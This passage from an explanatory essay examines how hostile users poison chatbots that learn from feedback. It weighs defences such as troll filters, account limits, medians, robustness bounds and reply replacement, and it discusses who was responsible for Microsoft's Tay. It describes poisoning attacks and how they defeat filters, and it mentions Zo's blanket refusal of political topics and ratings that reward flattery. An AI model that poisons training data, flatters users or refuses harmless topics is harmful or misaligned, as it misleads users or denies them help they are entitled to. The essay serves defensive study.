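| Discard whole users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
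| Discard some users, then single messages from the rest | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Score each message partly by its sender's other messages | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the best filter cut the classifier's error from 31 to 12 per cent. Even perfect filtering left an error of 8 per cent, because the classifier had less data to learn from. Discarding everything from a user did worse than discarding single messages. Ju and colleagues attribute this to losing the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave.

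The last filter in the table doesn't discard whole users. It gives each message the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the user's label, $g(x)$ is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha$ at one half, a doubtful label with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.25 if they average 0.2. A trustworthy user can therefore surprise the model occasionally without losing the message.

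Each run of the experiment used only about 200 training messages, so losing a few good ones mattered more than it would for a large company. Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and the method that considered each user's other messages was better at finding bad ones. But they asked paid workers whether each message was a good response, so the bad messages included dull or confused ones as well as hostile ones.

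### When the filter learns from the trolls

The last group of trolls in the SafetyMix table sent only cleverly worded unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. With no filter, the classifier's error was 21 per cent. Every filter that discarded messages raised it to between 28 and 38 per cent.

A likely reason is that the filter's own model learned from the trolls. In the collection that Ju and colleagues used, about one message in ten was unsafe. If the helpers' hundred messages followed that pattern, the model was trained on about ten unsafe messages with the right label and a hundred with the wrong one. It would learn to label such messages safe, as the trolls did. When a helper correctly labeled a similar message unsafe, the filter would discard that label because it didn't match the model's.

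The results for the filter that judged single messages fit this explanation. The filter found only 12 per cent of the trolls' messages, and 71 per cent of the messages it flagged for removal came from helpers. Ju and colleagues suggest a similar cause, noting that nobody in the data labelled this kind of message correctly.

This doesn't explain the worst result. The filter that discarded whole users reportedly removed 63 per cent of the trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rose to 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues give no reason. Trolls may also have mislabelled some of the messages used to decide when to stop training, which could have led the researchers to pick a bad version of the classifier.

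### Honest people who disagree

All the filters in this experiment treat disagreement with a model as a sign of bad feedback. That is reasonable when the model is usually right, but feedback is most valuable when the model is wrong.

Suppose a community uses a word affectionately that most people regard as an insult. Its members correctly label their messages as safe, but the model labels every message containing the word as unsafe. If five of a member's ten messages contain the word, the model's labels will differ from hers on at least those five. The rule that caught 94 per cent of trolls in the earlier example will then discard everything she sent, along with the messages of everyone else in the community who uses the word as often, so the model will never learn what the word means to them.

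Corrections to outdated facts have the same problem. If Oslo's airport reopens, the first travellers to tell the travel bot will contradict what it has learned. A filter may discard their messages until enough reports have changed its predictions, but those predictions can't change if it keeps discarding the reports.

SafetyMix measured part of this harm. With no trolls, most of the filters raised the error rate from 4 per cent to 5 or 6. The rise is small, but the test gives only an overall rate, and the harm to a minority could be much larger.

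*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a more capable language model could tell a valid correction from a bad one. On artificial test conversations, a language model acting as a judge preferred answers written without the user's feedback to answers written with it. If the feedback had improved the answers, as the title implies, a developer who used that judge as a filter would discard good advice.

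One remedy is to send disagreements to human reviewers instead of deleting them. Reviewers could keep the Oslo travellers' report after checking the airport's website. But this costs money and takes time, and reviewers may share the majority's view of the disputed word.

### Limits on accounts

A developer can limit how much each account contributes, as Bursztein recommended, without judging what anyone sends. Suppose attackers use ten accounts to send 180 of the 200 messages a chatbot receives about a local politician. If the developer uses at most three messages per account, the attackers contribute 30 messages against 20 honest ones, and their share falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The limit has no effect if sixty people send three messages each.

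Limits therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get. Otherwise an attacker can create fifty more and send one message from each. This also defeats filters that look for repeat offenders, because each account has no history to judge. Checking phone numbers or identity documents makes accounts harder to get, but it also deters honest users who want to stay anonymous, and it doesn't stop real people on a message board from coordinating an attack with their own accounts.

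Limiting how much the model can change in a day works like a smaller step size. It weakens a burst of hostile messages but also slows learning from honest users. A patient group of hostile users could still move the model a little every day.

### Averages that ignore extreme values

Another defence is to give extreme values less weight when combining feedback. If attackers send 5 per cent of messages, and theirs score 1 while everyone else's score 0, the average is 0.05. The median, or middle value, is still 0, so the attackers have no effect on it.

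The median makes things worse for the politician. With 180 attacking messages out of 200, the average is 0.9 and the median is 1. The median also doesn't reflect the views of an honest minority. If 30 per cent of users sincerely gave a score of 1, the median would still be 0.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) shows that combining the feedback more cleverly cannot fix this. It studies a learner that relies on other people's feedback when hostile users are the majority in some situations but not others. Suppose nine-tenths of the messages call the politician dishonest. The learner would receive the same messages whether those users were lying or telling the truth, so it needs outside information to tell which. The paper proves that outside checks are both necessary and sufficient in such situations.

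The developer has to aim these checks at the right subjects. If it checks a random 1,000 of 96,000 messages, it should expect only roughly two to be about the politician. It would do better to check a few messages on every subject, or to start with subjects where opinion has suddenly changed.

Some methods try to learn which sources are reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each source a lasting trust score, which can be negative. If someone nearly always prefers the worse of two answers, the system can learn from them by reversing their choices. But if two groups always disagree, the data alone can't show which is right. Checking a few of the answers would settle that.

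### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

Most defences have been shown to stop certain attacks, but a new attack may still get through. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead worked out a limit on the harm that, under certain conditions, any attacker could do, even one who watches the system learn and changes tactics in response.

In their model, a system updates its weights after every input. Each input has a fixed probability, $\varepsilon$, of coming from the attacker, who can see everything that has happened so far and choose any input within set bounds. Let $\ell(w)$ be the harm done while the system has weights $w$, and let $w'$ be the weights after the next update. Bose and colleagues proved that, for any function $\lambda$ the developer chooses, the long-run average harm is at most

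$$\max_{w,\,z}\;\Big(\ell(w) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(w')] - \lambda(w)\Big)$$

where $z$ is the attacker's input and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance. The expression adds the present harm to the expected change in $\lambda$. Over a long run, rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, and only the average harm remains. If the expression is never more than some number, the average harm can't be either.

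A running average shows how this works. Let ordinary messages have a value of 0, let the attacker choose any value $x$ from 0 to 1, and let the harm be the average itself, $v$. The developer can choose $\lambda(v) = v/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. An update is then expected to change $\lambda$ by $-v + \varepsilon x$, so the expression becomes

$$v - v + \varepsilon x = \varepsilon x \le \varepsilon$$

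An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the messages can't hold the long-run average above 0.05, however cleverly they time or vary them.

For more complicated systems, a developer can use the limit to choose settings, such as how strongly training keeps the weights small. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that best balance good performance on ordinary data against a low limit on harm. They tested the method on simple image classifiers and on reward models that score language-model answers, with the attacker controlling 1 to 5 per cent of the data. None of the attacks they tried did more harm than the calculated limit.

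The guarantee covers an average over a very long time, so it allows brief periods of serious harm, such as Tay's. Like Kloft and Laskov's limit, it also assumes that the attacker's share never changes, which is false during a burst. In the image tests, the attacker tried to make the classifier worse in general, so the results don't show how well the settings would protect one narrow subject. The calculations apply to estimates of averages and to linear models, which add up weighted features of the input. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning, which modern chatbots use, to future work.

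Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proved a related result for a system that learns online from people's choices between two options. They assumed that an attacker reverses at most $C$ of $K$ choices. With everything else fixed, and leaving out some slowly growing factors, the total reward the system loses by not acting perfectly from the start is at most about

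$$a\sqrt{K} + bC$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first part is the normal cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the attack. If an attacker can reverse only 100 choices in total, the attack costs a hundredth as much per choice after a million choices as after ten thousand. If the attacker always controls 1 per cent of the choices, the cost per choice stays the same however long the system learns. The proof also requires a fairly simple reward, the sum of weighted features, so this is still some way from a guarantee for a commercial chatbot.

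### Replacing bad replies instead of deleting them

A filter that deletes toxic examples from training data leaves behind the ones it misses. *Optimus* tested a defence that also uses the toxic examples it catches to teach the model what to do instead.

The researchers mixed toxic conversations into the data used to fine-tune LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion weights. The share of toxic messages that got a toxic reply rose from 8.8 per cent, when the model was fine-tuned without those conversations, to 50.8 per cent. When the researchers deleted the examples that their best classifier flagged, the share was still 28.2 per cent.

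The full defence replaces each flagged reply with a harmless one, such as a polite refusal to engage, and fine-tunes the model on the result. It then applies preference tuning, which pairs each harmless reply with the toxic one and marks the harmless one as better. This reduced toxic replies to between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent, depending on the kind of replacement.

The method helps even with a poor classifier, probably because the pairs teach the model a general difference that also applies to the toxic examples the classifier missed. One commercial classifier detected fewer than 20 per cent of the replies that ignored signs of a user's distress. With that classifier, the full defence still reduced toxic replies in a set of harder cases from 59.6 per cent to about 8 per cent.

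The researchers conclude that their method tolerates a classifier that misses 85 per cent of one kind of toxicity, but this is true for only two of the three kinds they tested. The third kind, replies that agreed with a toxic message, was the most common in that set, and 46 per cent of the model's replies were still toxic when the classifier missed it.

They also used the attack from Weeks and colleagues' experiment to test *Optimus* on a chatbot that its developer retrains on recent conversations. The rate of toxic replies to toxic messages fell from 54.8 to 0.6 per cent with *Optimus*, and to 18.1 per cent with an earlier filter. This is some of the better recent evidence that a developer can keep learning from conversations while hostile users try to spoil them.

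But this approach works because abuse is fairly easy to recognise and a harmless reply is easy to write. If a group wants a travel bot to prefer Lisbon, each of the group's messages looks like an ordinary opinion, and the developer has no obvious replacement for it. A toxicity filter would also have missed most of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the votes favoured false news and insecure code.

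### Giving ratings less power

A developer can also use ratings without making them the main goal of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system in commercial use whose developers trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation. The developers found that these predictions agreed well with their main measure of quality, but they concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for online reinforcement learning.

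They found several biases in the ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the bot was saying something like "have a good night", so the ratings rewarded flattery. Users also tended to wait for the final answer instead of rating a useful clarifying question, which favoured long answers over questions. And because people rated some activities, such as romantic role-play, more favourably than others, the model could predict ratings by recognising the activity without assessing the reply.

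The developers kept the predictions as extra scores for ranking several candidate answers, then trained on the best ones. This gives users' ratings some influence without letting them decide everything. It also reduces the effect of hostile ratings, although the developers were dealing with ordinary users' habits and did not test an attack. A small preference can still grow if the developer repeatedly selects answers and retrains on them, as happened in *Best-of-Venom*.

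### Tests before release, and going back

A test before release may still catch whatever gets past the filters. The test needs questions and answers that users can't influence, unlike OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o, which relied partly on user ratings.

A general test can easily miss a change in a model's answers on one subject. Suppose the old model gives a wrong answer to 5 per cent of questions about a politician and the new one to 10 per cent. With 20 such questions, the developer should expect one mistake from the old model and two from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it should expect about 50 and 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. But no developer can write 1,000 questions on every subject that somebody might attack.

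Comparing each version only with the one before it is also risky. If the developer accepts any update that lowers accuracy by less than two points, ten updates that each lower it by one point will all pass, and the model will end up ten points worse. The developer can catch this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

If a test or a complaint reveals a problem after release, the developer can restore an earlier version. This is simple when the damage came from the latest batch. But if a group began its campaign in March and the developer notices in June, it must either restore the February version and lose three months of honest feedback, or retrain that version on the later data without the group's messages. Retraining this way requires a record of which account sent each message, which the developer may no longer have if it anonymized the data to protect users' privacy.

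## Who was responsible for Tay, and is coordinated steering always an attack?

Microsoft bears much of the responsibility for Tay's posts because it let strangers publish through the bot's account without checking the posts. This is true whether Tay learned the abuse or only repeated it. The users who set out to produce abuse are responsible too. But coordinated steering isn't always wrong, since workers and artists can use similar methods to win fairer treatment from a platform.

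### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

In its apology, Microsoft called the episode a coordinated attack and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Both can be true, because a company can be careless about people who mean harm, but neither settles how much Microsoft should have foreseen. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee argued that a company cannot fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that developers need to test their systems with many people, often in public.

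Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They argue that developers of software that learns from the public should expect behaviour they did not anticipate and take precautions before release, and that not knowing how a program will behave "is no excuse". Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so its developers can usually trace an error to the code that caused it. Software that learns keeps changing, and its developers may not understand what it has become.

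They want developers to control what such a system learns from at first, to be open about what they don't know, and to test it for longer than other software. They also want a review board similar to those that universities use for experiments on people, and think it would probably have objected to Tay. In their view, a responsible experiment would have used volunteers and regulated what the volunteers could say to the bot.

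This argument fits Tay best if the bot learned from its users. If it only followed a fixed "repeat after me" rule, the abuse was predictable, and Microsoft's oversight is harder to excuse. A tester could have typed the command with an insult and seen the result in under a minute. Predicting what thousands of hostile messages would do to a learning model is much harder. ITPro's 2020 retrospective, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, notes that it is still unclear whether Microsoft built the repeat function or Tay picked it up. If Tay picked it up after release, testers could have missed it.

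The day after the launch, Caroline Sinders, a researcher who worked on chatbots, blamed Tay's design in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (Sinders, 2016). She pointed out that Microsoft had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a police chokehold in 2014, but not about Gamergate, domestic violence or rape. She wrote that a bot that "can be taught to be racist" has a design flaw, especially on a site with Twitter's history of harassment.

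Sinders assumed that racist questions were training Tay, which nobody has shown. Her criticism doesn't depend on that assumption, because Microsoft evidently knew some subjects needed special treatment but left out several obvious ones. Prepared answers on those subjects would also have blocked some of the abuse that users dictated, provided the program checked for the subjects before running the repeat command.

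Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, also thought Microsoft should have known better, since other developers were already working to a higher standard. But she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted it with Tony Veale, who made Twitter bots and had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for them didn't understand agency.

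### Could people have checked the tweets?

Miller and colleagues say that a professional should, at minimum, provide human monitoring during the first 24 hours. They argue that this would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive posts and the attackers from knowing whether they had succeeded.

A rough calculation suggests that people could have reviewed Tay's tweets before they were posted. If a reviewer needs five seconds to approve or reject a tweet, one person can handle 12 a minute, so nine people working at once could have kept up with the hundred or so Tay posted each minute. Microsoft would have needed more reviewers at busy times, and replies would have been slower, but the cost would have been small for a company of its size.

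Reviewers would still have missed some abusive replies. A reply such as "yes, totally" looks harmless to a reviewer who hasn't read the question. But checking the output works whether the abuse comes from a repeat command, a stored phrase or retrained weights. If Tay was learning from its users, it might have kept learning from abuse, but the reviewers would have seen its replies getting worse.

Microsoft could also have kept the repetition game out of public view. In a discussion among bot makers on Autostraddle, one participant argued that where Tay's bad words appeared was more of a problem than the words themselves. If a bot repeats an insult in a private chat, only the person who typed it sees it, but on Twitter the insult can also reach the person it targets.

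Microsoft shut Tay down within a day, but Miller and colleagues consider this only a partial defence. They point out that nobody outside the company knows whether staff were reacting to the tweets or to the public outcry about them.

### How much of the blame belongs to users?

The duty Miller and colleagues place on developers doesn't excuse anyone else. In 2008, they argued that everyone who trains, buys or deploys an artificial agent shares responsibility for avoiding harm. The people who goaded Tay would count as its trainers if it learned from them.

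If Tay only repeated what users typed, their responsibility is even clearer. Someone who dictated an insult and saw it posted wrote that insult, and Microsoft published it without checking it. If Tay learned from users, an insult it sent to a stranger that evening might draw on hundreds of messages from people who had never heard of that stranger. Some of those people meant to corrupt the bot, and others may have been joking in what they thought was a private game. Microsoft had chosen to combine their messages, and only Microsoft could have seen the combined effect.

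Many onlookers blamed either the users or the technology. For *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about Tay by different people, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. Some treated Tay as a victim, a naive program that humanity had corrupted. Others treated it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy don't say how common each view was, and they chose tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour or features, so their sample is better evidence of the range of reactions than of what most people thought.

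They find both views inadequate and propose "symbiotic agency", the idea that people and programs act through one another. On this account, Tay's tweets came from a combination of its designers' choices, its users' expectations and the culture of Twitter. They mainly compare Tay with XiaoIce, which used similar technology in China without similar trouble. The comparison suggests the setting mattered, but the two bots also differed in language and audience, and may have had different commands.

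Neff and Nagy say they are not trying to explain how Tay became antisocial, and their idea fits either version of events. A dictated tweet needs a person to supply the words and a program to post them, while a learned one needs many people and a training process. But we can know that several parties caused something without knowing who was at fault. If a driver and a pothole together cause a crash, people will still ask whether the driver was speeding and whether the council had ignored complaints about the road.

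New America also rejected the idea that Tay had simply reflected society, because Microsoft's choices shaped what Tay said. It recommended that developers consider who might get hurt where they release a bot, and that they let outsiders inspect its training data, despite the risk to privacy. An inspection would not have stopped users from dictating tweets, but it would have mattered a great deal for the replies that nobody dictated, if those came from text Microsoft had collected before the launch. In that case, Microsoft would be mainly responsible for those replies, rather than the people who happened to prompt them.

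Tay itself can't plausibly be held responsible. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that responsibility depends on agency and rationality, so a bot can't be directly responsible. New America made a related point about headlines that called Tay a neo-Nazi, noting that the bot could associate the word "Holocaust" with other words but didn't understand the event and had no coherent ideology.

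Twitter's role has received less attention. *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media* (Raicu, 2022) is an ethics case study in which students consider what habits social media encourage in their users, and whether Tay would have turned out differently on another platform. Even if it would have, Microsoft chose to release Tay on Twitter, whose problems were well known.

### What makes steering wrong?

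In computer security, people use "attack" for almost any deliberate attempt to make a system act against its owner's wishes. By that standard, drivers who coordinate to raise a ride-hailing app's prices are attackers, and so are listeners who rearrange playlists to help neglected artists. Calling them attackers doesn't settle whether they or the system's owner is in the right.

The users of /pol/ acted wrongly whether they were trying to change Tay or only wanted a screenshot, mainly because they harmed other people. Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Gamergate supporters had already harassed and who had not agreed to be part of anyone's experiment or joke.

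Miller and colleagues raise the same concern about developers. They compare Tay with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The Tesla's driver had chosen to try the system, but the lorry's driver had not. Microsoft and the people who attacked its bot both imposed risks on bystanders, and the attackers did so on purpose.

A good aim makes steering easier to defend but is rarely enough. Some of the users who attacked Tay could have claimed to be testing it, and Sinders thought it natural and useful for people to look for a machine's limits. That aim would justify trying the repeat command and telling Microsoft about it, but not hundreds of racist posts.

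Deception is a separate concern from harm. Miller and colleagues hold that developers should not build deception into software unless they can justify it in the particular case. They thought Microsoft came close to deception with Tay, because a young woman's face appeared beside every tweet while the text identifying the account as a bot took some effort to find. The same rule could apply to outsiders. A freelancer who adds an odd symbol to her résumé misleads employers if the symbol makes a platform list her under a skill she lacks, even though she has told no lie. Tay's "repeat after me" command involved no trick, but users later deceived people by posting screenshots that left out their own half of the exchange.

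The platform's power can also give people a reason to steer it. A driver whose income depends on an app's pricing program can't negotiate with the program, and the company may ignore individual complaints. Acting with other drivers may be her only way to have any influence. Tay's users had no such grievance, because the bot controlled nothing they needed and they could stop talking to it.

What a company has told people about their data also matters. A platform that never told users it trains on their behavior can hardly accuse them of breaking a promise to supply honest training data. Microsoft's advertising gave Tay's users some notice and invited them to influence the bot, but it didn't tell them that their words might affect strangers' conversations. The invitation made it fair for users to try to influence Tay, but it didn't give them permission to hurt others.

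### Is secrecy enough to make it manipulation?

One could argue that all covert coordination is manipulation, whatever the cause. Suppose a music service recommends whichever of two singers, Ana or Ben, has more plays. Ordinary listening gives Ana 300 plays and Ben 200. Fifty of Ben's fans secretly agree to play his song three more times each with the sound off, which brings him to 350. The service now recommends Ben, newcomers assume that more people enjoy his music, and Ana loses listeners because of a plan she couldn't see or respond to.

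Ben may be the more deserving singer, but his fans decided that for everyone else. If they may do this, so may a record company that can pay for a million plays, and before long the play count no longer reflects what people like. A rule with exceptions for good causes won't prevent this, because nearly every group thinks its cause is good.

The best reply is that the play count was never a neutral record of taste, because the service decides which songs people see and can secretly change the rules to suit itself. Its listeners also never promised that every play would be sincere. If groups had to announce their plans, the service could discard their data before it had any effect. Requiring workers to disclose their plans would therefore protect the side that already has more power. Most people accept that workers may plan a strike in private, even though the strike will inconvenience customers.

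This reply shows that secrecy isn't always manipulation, but it answers the service's complaint much better than Ana's, because she set none of the rules and has no more power than Ben. A group has a good case for secrecy when the harm falls mainly on the platform that sets the terms, and a weak one when it falls on people with no more power than the group. By that test, drivers seeking better pay have a stronger case than Ben's fans, although some of the harm falls on passengers. Companies that hide instructions in a "Summarize with AI" button have almost no case, since they mislead their own customers for profit.

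Users posted the method for the campaign against Tay on a public message board, where Microsoft's staff could have read it. Secrecy therefore wasn't what made the campaign wrong, and announcing the abuse in advance would not have made it any better.

### What Microsoft says it changed

NDTV (2016) reported on 2 April that Microsoft still planned to bring Tay back and was considering how much to control the way people used its tools. Microsoft released Zo instead. According to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, Zo refused to discuss anything remotely political, and critics thought Microsoft had overcorrected. Zo's refusals are the most visible change in a product, though they could have prevented some harmless conversations.

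Satya Nadella soon began to present Tay as a lesson in security. In an interview with Quartz in September 2016, he said AI had to withstand a "corpus attack", which pollutes the text a system learns from. He compared this to the floods of traffic used to knock websites offline. His description implies that Tay learned the abuse, but he offered no evidence for that.

Nadella also said that Tay was a research project, not a finished product, and that Microsoft was considering whether to try such systems on a different body of text before exposing them to the public. Calling Tay research is a risky defence, because Miller and colleagues think research on the public needs outside review.

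At the London launch of his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said that Tay had "really influenced our design principles" and that Microsoft needed to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). This is the clearest statement that Tay changed Microsoft's approach, and it is good evidence of how Nadella saw the episode, but he named no particular change.

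Microsoft had published general principles by then. Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016) lists the principles Nadella set out that June, which include guarding against bias and "algorithmic accountability", meaning that people can undo what an AI system does. In 2017 the company created the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board that could only give advice. ITPro reports that an Office of Responsible AI followed in 2018 to enforce policy, and that most of the policies were still in a pilot phase in 2020.

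These bodies exist, but their connection with Tay is less certain. ITPro describes the office's policies as safeguards "to prevent a repeat of Tay", but Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, doesn't mention Tay in any of the remarks the magazine quotes. The office also dealt with facial recognition and loan decisions, which would have given Microsoft reason to create it even without Tay.

The documents closest to Tay's failure are about chatbots. Microsoft (2018) introduced ten guidelines for building them in a post by Lili Cheng, a vice-president. She recommended software that detects offensive text and advised keeping a pizza-ordering bot away from race, religion and politics. She credited lessons from Cortana, Zo and a 1990s program called Comic Chat, but not from Tay. Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, a training course for developers based on the guidelines, includes the line "You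 are responsible for your bot’s actions." Microsoft (2019) announced a research paper on protecting AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction".

A later Microsoft training page, *Prepare for the implications of responsible AI*, states that users discovered Tay could learn from bigoted language. It adds that Microsoft then developed advanced content filters and "supervisors" for systems that learn automatically, and that models such as Bing Chat build on these insights. It doesn't explain what a supervisor does, when Microsoft introduced one or whether it worked. The filters were not a new idea, since Lee's apology mentions "a lot of filtering" before Tay's release.

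Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent about the lesson of Tay. A post on one of its technical blogs calls Tay an early example of data poisoning, but Microsoft then describes users combining "repeat after me" with racist language so that Tay would repeat it, which is dictating Tay's output rather than corrupting its training data. Fixing a repeat command is a different problem from learning to protect training data, and Microsoft has not published a technical account that shows which it did.
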